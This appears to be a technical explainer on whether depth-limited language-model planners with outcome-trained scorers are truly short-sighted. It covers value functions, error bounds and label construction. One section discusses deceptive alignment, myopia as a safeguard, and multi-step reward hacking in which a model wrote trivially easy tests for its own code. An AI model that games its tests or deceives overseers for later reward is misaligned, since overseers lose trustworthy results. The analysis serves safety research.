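# Shallow language-model search with outcome-trained scorers: how far ahead it really looks

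## Shallow search in language models and why limited depth looked like limited foresight

A language model normally writes its answer in one pass, choosing each word based on the words before it. Since 2023 researchers have also put models inside search procedures, in which the model drafts several possible next steps, something scores the drafts, and the system continues from the highest-scoring one. Two early examples are Tree of Thoughts, which searches over lines of reasoning and has a language model rate each partial solution, and RAP (reasoning via planning), in which the model also simulates how a line would continue. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to agents that write programs or use websites, and so get feedback from an environment as well as from their own text.

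Language-model search often stops after a step or two because the number of possibilities grows very fast. Whether a planner that examines one step before committing is short-sighted depends on its scores. If the scorer learned to predict whether the whole attempt will succeed, its score for the next step already includes a forecast about steps the planner never examined. Such a planner still seems short-sighted, and some proposals for safe AI have relied on limits on search depth like this one.

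### One bug, three candidate steps

Suppose a language model has to fix a program that crashes whenever someone uploads an empty file. The model has a copy of the code, a command line and some tests. It takes one action at a time, such as opening a file or editing a line, and reads the result. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training agents for this work, sorts the actions into navigation, editing and execution, and an attempt ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a step limit.

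A *step* is a single unit chosen by the planner. Here it is an action in the environment, but in other settings it may be a line of reasoning or a call to an external tool. The *policy* is the rule that proposes or picks the next step, which here is the language model. An *episode* is one attempt, from first step to final result. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the attempt went. In bug fixing, it is usually given once, at the end, and is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

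After processing the error message, the model proposes three next steps. Step A wraps the failing line in code that hides the error. Step B writes a short script that reproduces the crash without changing the program. Step C rewrites the whole upload module. For each step, a scorer estimates the chance that the episode will end with all tests passing, giving 0.15 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.35 for C (the figures are invented). The planner drops A and C, runs B, processes the output and gets three new proposals from the model.

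This procedure forms a small *search tree*. The root is the attempt so far, each proposed step is a branch, and the partial attempt where expansion stops is a *leaf*. *Search depth* is the number of steps the planner expands before scoring, which is one here. The model or rule that scores the leaves is the *leaf evaluator*. At depth two, the planner would draft three follow-ups to each proposal and score nine leaves. At depth twenty, it would have to score about 3.5 billion, so practical planners stop early and use the evaluator's scores instead of searching the rest of the tree.

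Step B has the highest score although it repairs nothing. Its 0.60 reflects what tends to happen after a programmer can trigger a crash at will, which is all outside the search tree. An evaluator that rated how the program behaves immediately after the step would favor Step A, because the crash has disappeared. Both searches have a depth of one and use the same proposals and the same rule for choosing among them.

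*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner very close to this one. A fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter policy model drafts four candidate actions, and a second language model, called a critic, scores each before any of them runs. The agent executes the highest-scoring action and repeats the process. The critic was trained on 80,000 earlier attempts, each with an *outcome label* that records only whether the whole attempt solved the issue (1) or not (0). On 50 random problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, this search raised the average success rate from 22.8% to 32.4%. The planner looks only one step ahead partly because the agent works inside a software container whose state nobody can reliably save and restore, so it cannot try a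 branch, go back and try another.

Some evaluators are not trained on outcomes. Zhou and colleagues, for example, use the language model itself without training a scorer. They prompt it to judge how correct a partial attempt is and combine its answer with a measure of self-consistency. Their system still uses outcomes, because the search runs attempts to the end and uses the results to update the scores of the steps that led there. An observer who knows only that a planner scores its leaves therefore can't infer much about how far ahead it looks.

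### Discounting and value

How much a distant success counts depends on the *discount factor*, written $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay. With steps numbered from 0 to $T-1$ and a single reward $r$ at the end, Zainullina and colleagues define the discounted result, seen from step $t$, as

$$R_t = \gamma^{T-t-1}\, r.$$

A success twenty steps ahead counts for 0.82 with $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.12 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and nothing with $\gamma = 0$. When $\gamma = 0$, every step except the final one has a result of zero, whatever it leads to.

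The *value under a policy* is the expected final result if that policy continues from the given point:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $s$ the attempt so far. A closely related quantity, the action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected result of taking step $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. When the reward is 1 or 0 and $\gamma$ equals 1, both are just probabilities of success. One can estimate them by sampling *rollouts*, which are continuations of a partial attempt to its end, and counting how many succeed. *Optimal value* is the expected final result if the best possible policy takes over instead. The two can lie far apart. A model that reproduces crashes well but bungles four repairs in ten might have a value of 0.60 after step B, where an expert programmer would succeed almost every time.

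Zainullina and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ in the critic's training while keeping the search depth at one. As $\gamma$ approached 1, the success rate rose and the attempts became longer. From reading the attempts, they found that the longer horizon helped the agent avoid skipping steps such as testing or reproducing the issue, which earn no immediate reward. Reading transcripts is informal, and a higher success rate does not by itself measure foresight. Still, the trend is what one would expect if the foresight comes from the score.

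### Why a short-sighted system looked safe

Much of the interest in short-sighted AI comes from a worry about deception. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines *deceptive alignment* as a system deliberately disempowering humans to achieve a long-horizon goal that it knows differs from the intended one. Such a system would first have to behave well for a while, giving up whatever its own goal would have had it do in that time. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents, describes deception as sacrificing reward now for reward later. An agent that gives no weight to later reward has no motive to make that sacrifice.

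The same reasoning applies to sabotage that takes several steps. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote the code, which was evaluated with the help of those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise its total reward over an episode, produced tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. This is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model gains high reward in an unintended way that needs at least two steps working together. Easy tests bring the model no special benefit until it writes the code, so if training ignores that later benefit when it reinforces the first step, the incentive to write easy tests disappears.

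*Open Problems with Myopia* boils the matter down to a button. An agent that presses it gets +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. If $\gamma$ now stands for the weight that the agent gives to the next episode, pressing is worth $1 - 10\gamma$. An agent with $\gamma$ below 0.1 presses, and a more patient one refrains. Refraining looks like the sensible choice, and the essay likens it to the marshmallow test, in which a child does better by waiting. But it has the same structure as deception, because the agent gives up reward now to have more later, and so the essay is after agents that reliably press. (It also lists several ways in which an agent with no weight on the future might refrain anyway.)

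A reader of the essay objected that an action in one episode should not affect the reward of another, since training normally treats episodes as independent. The reply was that the example breaks this independence on purpose, because a concern for later episodes would otherwise stay hidden. An agent could plan expertly over a hundred steps within an episode and still press the button. Indifference to the next episode is thus a much weaker requirement than indifference to the next step, and it is easy to test for the wrong one.

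Deception requires ability as well as motive, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists long-term planning among the capacities that let a system sustain a deceptive strategy. One possible safeguard is therefore to limit how far ahead a system plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) presents such a limit as a safety feature. Its "short time horizon agent" acts indefinitely but plans only $N$ steps ahead in an internal model of the world. The agent never works on new capabilities that would take more than $N$ steps to become useful, which makes its actions easier for an overseer to interpret. Errors in the reward function about far-future events have no immediate safety implications. The paper adds that human opponents could exploit the agent's short-sightedness in an all-out fight.

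The argument holds for the agent in that paper, given a good enough model of the world, because the agent plans only to step $N$ and uses no estimate of what comes afterwards. A leaf evaluator that predicts final success provides such an estimate. With this evaluator, $N$ still limits how far ahead the planner searches explicitly, but consequences beyond step $N$ can also affect its choice.

### Four things called a short horizon

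The words "myopic" and "short horizon" cover at least four properties, and a system can have any of them without the rest.

One is a discount factor of zero ($\gamma = 0$), a property of the objective that means only the immediate reward counts. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls such agents "time-limited myopic" and describes them as having a time discount *rate* of zero. This can mislead readers with a background in economics, where a zero discount rate means that the future counts in full.

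Small search depth is a property of the procedure a system uses to make a decision when it runs. Recent writing on agents often calls this depth the "horizon". *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), for example, calls an agent "single-step horizon" if it simulates one step ahead before each action, and "full-horizon" if it plans the complete sequence of actions before it runs any tool. These labels describe how much the agent plans before it acts. They don't specify what its training rewarded, so a single-step agent may well have learned from final results alone.

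*Myopic training* reinforces each step only by its own immediate score. Farquhar and colleagues write its aim as a policy that maximizes $r(s, \pi(s))$, the reward for the next action, with no term for later rewards; they note that this is equivalent to setting $\gamma = 0$. The immediate score can still depend on predicted long-term effects. It may include *approval*, an overseer's judgment of how good a step is, given before the consequences are seen, and an overseer can approve of a step because of what it should bring about next year. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a case of this sort in his report *Scheming AIs*. A developer wants a model that maximizes a company's profit over a year but cannot wait a year for each training signal, and so rewards short episodes according to whether the behaviour seems likely to lead to profit. If the model does come to pursue long-term results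 (it may instead learn to please the evaluator), the evaluator's predictions, rather than the length of the episode, limit how far ahead it looks.

*Myopic cognition* is decision-making inside a model that gives no weight to later consequences. The argument about deception depends on it, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that myopic training might produce it but is not sufficient, and acknowledges that nobody has yet defined it precisely. Farquhar and colleagues point out that agents with myopic training can still have policies that work over long time horizons, just as models that learn only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) produce coherent paragraphs. Such coherence does not prove that a model weighs later consequences, but it does show that a model's behaviour cannot be inferred from the length of its training signal.

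The bug-fixing planner plainly has one of these properties, small search depth. Its critic learned from final results, and it worked best with a discount factor close to 1. The search depth has no bearing on what goes on inside the language model that drafts the steps.

### The claim to be tested

On this account, a planner that searches only one or two steps deep but scores its leaves by predicted eventual success acts on consequences far beyond the steps it expands. Designers outside the language-model field already rely on this. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds a learned estimate of long-term value to the rewards of the next few steps so that it "does not return myopic plans". Depth still mattered in one of the paper's control tasks, where planning five steps ahead clearly beat planning one step ahead, both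 in reward and in how rarely a safety mechanism had to intervene. Planning nine steps ahead gave faster learning than five but the same final performance.

A planner can steer towards far-future outcomes even when no part of it is trained to bring them about. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) explains that a model can forecast the effects of its own outputs without any training pressure to cause those effects. A leaf evaluator could be a disinterested forecaster in this sense. The planner around it would still steer towards an outcome, because it picks whichever step has the best forecast. The paper also allows reasoning about downstream consequences in the software around its predictor, but only through explicit, audited criteria.

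Calling the shallow planner a "full-horizon optimizer" conflates two horizons. The *evaluation horizon* is how far into the future the leaf score accounts for consequences; in the bug-fixing case, it extends to the end of the episode. The *optimization horizon* is the number of future steps over which choices are jointly optimized against reward, and here it may be as short as one. Step B's score of 0.60 was based on the assumption that the model would continue in its usual way. The planner did not search for the best sequence of twenty steps, and a step that helps only when an unusual sequence follows it would have received a low score.

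In one limiting case, shallow search loses no foresight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) gives the textbook result that an agent knowing the exact optimal value of every available action can behave optimally by always taking the highest-valued one, with no deeper search. But a critic trained on the outcomes of ordinary attempts learns something closer to value under the policies that made those attempts. The best step must also be among the candidates, which is not guaranteed when a planner drafts only three or four. We can calculate mathematically how much foresight remains when the scores are approximate and the proposals few.

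## Working out how far ahead a depth-limited planner looks

### The n-step objective

A planner with search depth $n$ adds up two things for each sequence of $n$ steps: the rewards it would collect inside the search tree, and the leaf evaluator's score for the partial attempt it would reach. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, write the objective, for robots, as

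$$\max_{a_0,\ldots,a_{n-1}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{n}\,\hat V(s_n)\right].$$

The attempt so far is $s_0$, the step taken at position $t$ is $a_t$, and $\hat V(s_n)$ is the leaf's score. The planner carries out only $a_0$, observes the result and solves the whole problem again from the new position.

When steps have uncertain results, a planner does better if its second choice can depend on the result of the first. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) therefore maximizes over rules for choosing steps rather than over fixed sequences of steps, and the arguments below use that version. The two versions agree for pure reasoning in text, because each new line is added to the existing text and the result is certain. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) relies on this when it equates the value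 of adding a token with the value of the longer text. Tool calls are less predictable, so the planner has to predict the tool's output, run the call in a copy of the environment, or score the action before its result exists, as the critic of Zainullina and colleagues does.

Control engineers and game programmers used this design long before language models. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when optimizing over a short moving window and adding an estimate of later costs was part of the folklore of control and operations research. In chemical plants it became known as model predictive control, and engineers call the leaf score a terminal cost. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, searched only one or two moves ahead because dice rolls widen the tree so quickly. A neural network scored the positions it reached,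 and the 1996 version also simulated games onward from them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses the same design with a much longer and more selective search.

### Three leaf scores

Suppose first that every leaf gets a score of zero. The planner then counts $n$ rewards and ignores everything later. (Developers can truncate training in a similar way, by reinforcing each step only with the next $M$ rewards.)

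A small control problem shows how badly this can go. A controller has to bring a number $x$ to zero. At each step it adds some amount $u$ to $x$ and incurs a penalty of $x^2+u^2$. Bertsekas analyses problems of this form; here all the constants are 1. With depth one and a zero leaf score, the controller minimizes $x^2+u^2$ by setting $u=0$, since it cannot change the current $x$. It does the same at every later step, so $x$ never changes and the penalties continue forever. With depth two it halves $x$ at each step, for a total penalty of $1.667x^2$, compared with $1.618x^2$ for the best possible controller. But depth one with a crude leaf score of $2x^2$ gives a total of only $1.625x^2$, so a rough estimate of the future helps slightly more here than an extra step of search.

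In *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, Hatch and Boots (2021) likewise argue that a robot controller that predicts only a few steps can in effect plan over an infinite horizon if its terminal cost is an accurate value function. In their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) recommend the less ambitious remedy of imposing some condition on where the plan ends, so that a greedy controller does not drive the system into a bad state just past that point.

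At the other extreme, the leaf evaluator returns the optimal value, $V^*$. This value satisfies Bellman's equation,

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma V^*(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the position after step $a$. Hardt and Recht explain the idea with driving directions: if the best route from Seattle to Los Angeles goes through San Francisco, the rest of that route is also the best way from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

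The equation shows why exact optimal values make deeper search unnecessary. Take a tree of depth $n$ with $V^*$ at its leaves and look at the last choice, $a_{n-1}$. The planner picks the step that maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r(s_{n-1},a)+\gamma V^*(s_n)]$, and by Bellman's equation that maximum is $V^*(s_{n-1})$. The bottom layer can therefore go, with $V^*(s_{n-1})$ written at the nodes above it. After $n-1$ such removals, what remains is

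$$\max_{a_0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma V^*(s_1)\right],$$

which does not contain $n$. The steps that attain this maximum are exactly the optimal first steps, so a planner of depth one chooses as well as a planner of depth fifty.

The proof needs exact optimal values, which *Collab* (2025) notes are unavailable in practice for language-model decoding. It also needs chance events to stay hidden until the planner acts. Merlis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*, studies agents that see in advance how random events several steps ahead will turn out. For such agents, model predictive control with values computed backwards from the end can do exponentially worse than the best policy, because those values ignore how much the agent gains from seeing the outcomes before it chooses. An agent that tries out branches in exact copies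 of its environment could have this problem if the copies reproduced the real environment's random events.

The third kind of leaf score is the value under a policy $\pi$. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses this score with the base language model as $\pi$. A planner with these scores does at least as well as $\pi$, because the best plan in its tree is worth at least as much as imitating $\pi$ for $n$ steps, which yields exactly $V^{\pi}(s_0)$.

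The planner keeps this gain even though it replans after every step. After the first step, it could still finish the old plan and then follow $\pi$ for one more step, and it departs from that only for something at least as good. Efroni and colleagues use this to prove that the planner does at least as well as $\pi$ from every starting point, with equality everywhere only if $\pi$ was already optimal. The guarantee holds when the scores are exact and the search covers all possible steps.

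How much a planner gains from a poor policy's values depends on the task. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested an extreme case, a policy that acts at random. They computed complete tables for 155 deterministic environments, mostly Atari games, Procgen levels and small grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, always taking the action with the highest value under the random policy was optimal, and nearly all the others needed only a few steps of search in addition.

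In one of their constructed examples, all reward arrives at the end of the episode, yet a search of depth one still finds the best steps because random rollouts from the leaves give the planner information about that reward. In another, only one sequence of steps earns anything. The random policy's values still rank the first step correctly, but with four options per step and ten steps, the correct first step's value is higher by only 1/262,144 of the reward, a gap that only an extremely precise evaluator could detect. None of these environments involves a language model, and there is no particular reason to expect the two-thirds figure to hold for software tasks.

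### A ten-step example

In tasks like bug fixing, reward comes only at the end. If the tree stops before then, all the reward terms in the objective are zero and $\gamma^n$ scales every leaf at the same depth equally, so the planner's preferences come entirely from the leaf scores.

Suppose an agent repairing a program can start with step X or step Y, and the tests that determine success run ten steps later. Step X is a routine patch, after which the attempt succeeds half the time whichever of two follow-ups the agent chooses. Step Y is a search through the program's history, which helps only if the agent then reads one particular old change. The base policy reads that change one time in three, and the attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9. If the agent does anything else, the attempt fails. Assume that nothing the agent does after the follow-up alters these odds. Under the base policy,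 Y is worth $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.9 = 0.3$.

| Planner | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth one, value under the base policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | X |
| Depth two, value under the base policy | 0.5 | 0.9 | Y |
| Depth one, optimal value | 0.5 | 0.9 | Y |

The first planner wrongly rejects Y because its scores leave out its own later planning. The scores do account for the distant future, since they correctly forecast an event ten steps away, but they are based on what the base policy would do after Y. In fact, the planner itself would make the next choice, and it would compare follow-ups worth 0.9 and 0 and take the one worth 0.9.

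### Evaluation horizon and optimization horizon

All three planners in the table have an evaluation horizon of ten steps, but their optimization horizons differ. The first planner's is one step and the second's is two. The third, like the first, searches only one step, but its optimization horizon extends to the end of the episode because its leaf scores are optimal values, which were computed by maximizing over every later choice. Search depth is therefore a lower limit on the optimization horizon, and the leaf score can extend the horizon beyond that depth.

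*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) separates the two kinds of shortfall in its analysis of robot planners. One term, $\epsilon_V$, bounds the error in estimating a policy's value, and another, $\epsilon_P$, bounds how far that policy falls short of the best one. In the example, $\epsilon_P$ is 0.6, the difference between 0.9 and 0.3 after step Y, and $\epsilon_V$ is zero, so better forecasting would not help the first planner.

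The label "full-horizon optimizer" therefore suits the third planner but not the first, although consequences up to the end of the episode influence both. When the scores come from the base policy, a long plan gets full credit only if that policy would carry it out anyway. The label becomes more accurate as the scores approach optimal values, which can happen without changing the search depth.

Reinforcement learning for language models often aims at something in between. The training objective is reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model's probabilities, with a weight $\beta$ on the penalty. *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, supplies the size of the drift. For a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$, *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives the optimal value of this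 objective as

$$V^*_\beta(x)=\beta\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. The average runs over that model's own responses, so developers can estimate an optimal value from ordinary samples, without first finding the optimal policy.

The same kind of average over the follow-ups in the example gives X a score of 0.5 for every $\beta$ and Y a score of $\beta\ln(\tfrac13 e^{0.9/\beta}+\tfrac23)$. A heavy penalty brings Y's score close to 0.3, and a light one brings it close to 0.9. Y scores higher than X when $\beta$ is below about 0.48. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, in general, the penalized values converge to the ordinary optimal values as $\beta$ goes to zero with the original model held fixed.

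*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) claims that the base model's values are enough to estimate the optimum of the penalized objective. *$Q\sharp$* (2025) argues that guiding a model by those values is not guaranteed to reach that optimum. It uses the optimal values for the penalized objective instead, and achieves higher accuracy and less drift than earlier methods of this kind.

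The objection matters less for a planner that always keeps the top-scoring step, at least in one common case, where the only randomness is the model's own sampling and the final result is 1 or 0. If the base model succeeds from some point with probability $p$, the formula becomes $\beta\ln(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta})$, which rises with $p$. Ranking steps by the penalized optimum then gives the same order as ranking them by the base model's success rate. The gaps between scores still change, which matters for a system that samples steps in proportion to their scores. The order could switch in the example with X and Y because some of the randomness was outside the model's control.

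### Retraining on the planner's own choices

Developers can update the scores to reflect the planner's choices. They run the planner, treat its choices as the new policy, and train a new evaluator to predict the results of that policy. In the example, the planner always takes the good follow-up after Y, so an exact new evaluator gives Y a score of 0.9, and the depth-one planner then chooses Y.

This alternation between evaluating a policy and improving it is *policy iteration*, a standard method in reinforcement learning. With exact values and a search over every possible step, it finds an optimal policy for a $T$-step episode in at most $T/n$ rounds, rounded up. In the first round, the planner chooses optimally within $n$ steps of the end, because the tree covers the rest of the episode. The new evaluator gives the optimal values for those positions, so in the second round the planner chooses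 optimally up to $2n$ steps from the end. Each further round adds another $n$ steps of optimization to the leaf score, while the search depth stays the same. A ten-step episode therefore takes at most ten rounds at depth one, or five at depth two.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the two procedures and shows that AlphaZero follows this loop. The program plays against itself using tree search, and its network learns from the games both to judge positions and to propose moves. Bertsekas points out that the trained network is too inaccurate for AlphaZero to play from without search, and that search improves on it greatly. He credits the success of chess programs of this type mainly to long lookahead, ahead of the position evaluator. Depth therefore still matters when the evaluator is good, although the search stops well short of the end of most games and needs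 the evaluator for the rest.

Learned evaluators leave some error in each round. For games in which players move simultaneously, *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) bounds the distance $e_k$ between the evaluator's values and the optimal ones after $k$ rounds. When the largest error over all positions serves as the measure, the bound is

$$e_{k+1}\le\gamma^{n}e_k+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ covers the new errors of a round, including those from fitting the network. Over many rounds the distance settles at no more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^n)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ that is 100 times the error of a single round at depth one, and about 20 times at depth five. Retraining thus narrows the gap to the optimum, but may not close it.

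The planner also has to try the steps it currently underrates. In the example it always chooses X, so new attempts contain no evidence about Y, and an evaluator trained only on those attempts may keep scoring Y at 0.3. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a similar problem with AlphaZero in tic-tac-toe. The value errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training, and in some of these it confidently predicted a loss where the true result was a win, or the reverse. The program still played optimally with search, but much worse without it. *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (2019) reports that AlphaZero performed poorly in some simple one-player environments and suggests unstructured exploration as the cause.

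### What errors in the scores can cost

Suppose every leaf score lies within $\epsilon$ of the optimal value. A planner of depth one can overrate the step it takes by $\epsilon$ and underrate the best step by $\epsilon$, so the step it takes is worth at most $2\epsilon$ less than the best one. Over an undiscounted episode of $T$ steps these losses add up to at most

$$2\epsilon T.$$

With ten steps and $\epsilon=0.02$, the bound is 0.4. If the best possible policy succeeds 90% of the time, the planner is guaranteed to succeed only 50% of the time.

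With discounting, the classic result by Singh and Yee, which Sikchi and colleagues quote, puts the loss at no more than $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Their own theorem extends it to search depth $n$ (they write $H$). If $J^*$ is the expected discounted result of the best policy and $J_n$ that of the planner, then

$$J^*-J_n\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma^{n}}\left[C(\epsilon_m,n,\gamma)+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^{n}\epsilon_v\right].$$

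The leaf-score error $\epsilon_v$ matters less as the search gets deeper. The term $C$ comes from errors $\epsilon_m$ in the planner's predictions of what its steps will do. It grows with depth because a longer simulation has more chances to go wrong. The remaining term, $\epsilon_p$, is the loss from failing to find the best plan inside the tree.

The table evaluates the bound for $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon_v=0.02$ and a perfect search, with rewards and values no larger than 1.

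| Search depth | Bound with perfect predictions of each step's effect | Bound with $\epsilon_m=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 2.19 |

If the steps are lines of text, the first column applies, because appending a line has no uncertain effect. Deeper search then always improves the guarantee. If the planner must predict tool outputs, even a small prediction error makes the guarantee worse again beyond a moderate depth. Entries above 1 guarantee nothing, because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1.

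These bounds are loose because they assume an evaluator that errs by the full amount, in the worst direction, at every step. Overrating every leaf by 0.02 does no harm because their order stays the same. The planner also loses nothing when the best step leads by more than $2\epsilon$. Y's optimal value exceeds X's by 0.4, so a planner whose evaluator is always off by less than 0.2 would choose as well as one with exact values. The planner chooses wrongly only when steps are close in value, so it loses little by doing so.

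Bertsekas gives a further reason. Choosing one step by its leaf score amounts to applying one round of Newton's method, a fast way to solve equations, to Bellman's equation. Near the solution, each round shrinks the error far more than proportionally. In the control problem above, the leaf score of $2x^2$ is off by $0.38x^2$, but the controller falls short of optimal by only $0.007x^2$. *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) similarly proves that when a learned controller is followed by one such correction, the remaining loss is proportional to the square of the controller's error. This advantage can disappear far from the solution, as it did with the zero leaf score, which left the controller standing still.

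Deeper search can compensate for a poor evaluator. In DeepSea, a small benchmark environment, *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) increased the lookahead to 100 steps and still found improvements. Lu and colleagues built a planner that searches further when its value estimates disagree with each other or with the rewards it finds. They tested it on simulated robots whose circumstances changed without warning. One comparison system, which chose actions from learned values without a long search, matched a new target speed but fell over. Its values were meant to cover the long run, but they described conditions that no longer held, so it acted short-sightedly.

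The $\epsilon$ in these bounds measures distance from the *optimal* value, which is easy to overlook when reading a critic's test results. A critic that predicts the base policy's success rate perfectly is still off by 0.6 after step Y. Accuracy on held-out attempts shows how well the critic knows the policy that made them. Whether that policy comes close to the best one is a separate matter, and it depends on how developers trained the critic and on whose attempts. (Picking the highest score also favors leaves whose scores err upwards, so the errors among chosen steps tend to be worse than average.)

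### Steps that never enter the tree

Even with exact optimal values, a planner cannot choose a step that the language model never proposed. A chess program can list every legal move, but a language model has far too many possible next lines to list, so the planner evaluates only a few. In the bound of Sikchi and colleagues, this loss is part of $\epsilon_p$, which search depth does not reduce by the factor $\gamma^n$ that applies to the leaf error.

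The depth-two planner in the example found the good follow-up because it examined every option. If it instead draws $k$ follow-ups from the base policy, it finds the good one with probability $1-(2/3)^k$, which is about 33% for one draw and about 80% for four. Otherwise, Y looks worthless and the planner takes X.

The probability falls quickly for rarer steps. If the policy proposes a step 5% of the time, four draws have about a 19% chance of including it. If a plan needs ten such steps, each at a different point, the planner's draws will include all ten about once in 20 million attempts, however good its scores are. The policy alone would produce the plan far less often, about once in ten trillion attempts.

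Drawing more proposals or more varied ones would help, but it can also lead the planner to situations where its evaluator has had little training. Sikchi and colleagues encountered this problem in robot control. Their planner gathered the data, but the value function described a separate, simpler policy, and this mismatch could destabilize learning. They therefore kept the planner's action sequences close to those the simpler policy would propose. This protects the evaluator's accuracy but rules out some plans that the policy would be unlikely to propose.

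## Telling what a leaf score predicts from how it was trained

A leaf evaluator's training labels are a better guide than its name to how far ahead its score predicts. A scorer learns to predict its labels, so its evaluation horizon extends to the latest event that could have changed them. If the label for step 3 depends on whether the tests pass at step 30, the score for step 3 is a forecast about step 30, but if the label depends only on whether step 3 is valid, the score covers only step 3. Names such as value model, verifier, outcome reward model and process reward model are a poor guide because developers apply some of them to scorers with very different training.

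### Copying the final result to every partial attempt

The simplest outcome training needs one label per attempt. Developers sample many attempts from a language model, check each final answer, and give every partial attempt the same label as the full attempt it came from. The early lines of a failed solution therefore get a 0 even if they were correct. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) proved that a scorer trained on these labels still learns the probability that a partial attempt will eventually succeed.

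Take $n$ attempts at one question. Attempt $i$ has $m_i$ steps and the final label $y_i$, and $S_i^{(1:t)}$ stands for its first $t$ steps. Training adjusts the scorer $f$ to minimize the squared error

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i}\left(f(S_i^{(1:t)})-y_i\right)^2.$$

Now pick one partial attempt $x$, and suppose that $k$ of the sampled attempts begin with it and $c$ of those succeed. If its score is $v$, the terms of $L$ that contain $v$ add up to

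$$c(1-v)^2+(k-c)v^2.$$

The derivative is $2(kv-c)$, which is zero at $v=c/k$, so the best score for $x$ is the share of successes among the attempts that pass through it. With more samples, this share approaches the probability of success given $x$. For example, if ten attempts have the same first two lines and six succeed, scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give total squared errors of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.5.

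This probability is the value under the policy that wrote the attempts. It also minimizes cross-entropy, the other common training loss. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) trained an outcome reward model in much the same way, repeating one target at every token, but used only the score at the final token. Given a full solution, such a model's score estimates whether the solution is correct, but given only the beginning, it predicts whether the attempt will succeed.

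The proof assumes that training can freely set the score of each partial attempt. Yu and colleagues sampled 100 attempts per training question, and in a word problem few of these will share their exact wording beyond the first line or so. If a partial attempt occurs only once, the formula returns that attempt's own label. The scores are useful probabilities only because a neural network gives similar scores to similar texts, and so averages over near-copies. How well it does this has to be tested.

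In 2023 the method set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, among open models of up to 13 billion parameters. With a scorer built on Mistral-7B and 100 candidates, it reached 84.7%. This is weak evidence of planning, because the same scorer also reached 84.7% by ranking 100 finished solutions. The results on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, are stronger evidence. A Llama2-7B model solved 11% of the puzzles with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It solved 65.3% when the scorer chose among 20 finished attempts, and 78.7% when the scorer guided the steps with 20 candidates.

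### Rollout labels

Copied labels depend on different attempts passing through similar points. Sampling several continuations from each step is more direct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step in a math solution as its potential to lead to the correct answer. It measures this by having a language model, called the completer, finish the solution several times from that step.

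Suppose the completer makes eight rollouts and three reach the correct answer. The *soft label* is the share of successes, $3/8=0.375$. The *hard label* is 1 because at least one rollout succeeded, and it would be 0 only if all eight had failed.

The soft label estimates the value under the completer's policy. With eight rollouts the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the true probability is 0.375. *SCAN* (2025), which treats training scorers on such labels as learning from noisy data, describes the noise as considerable.

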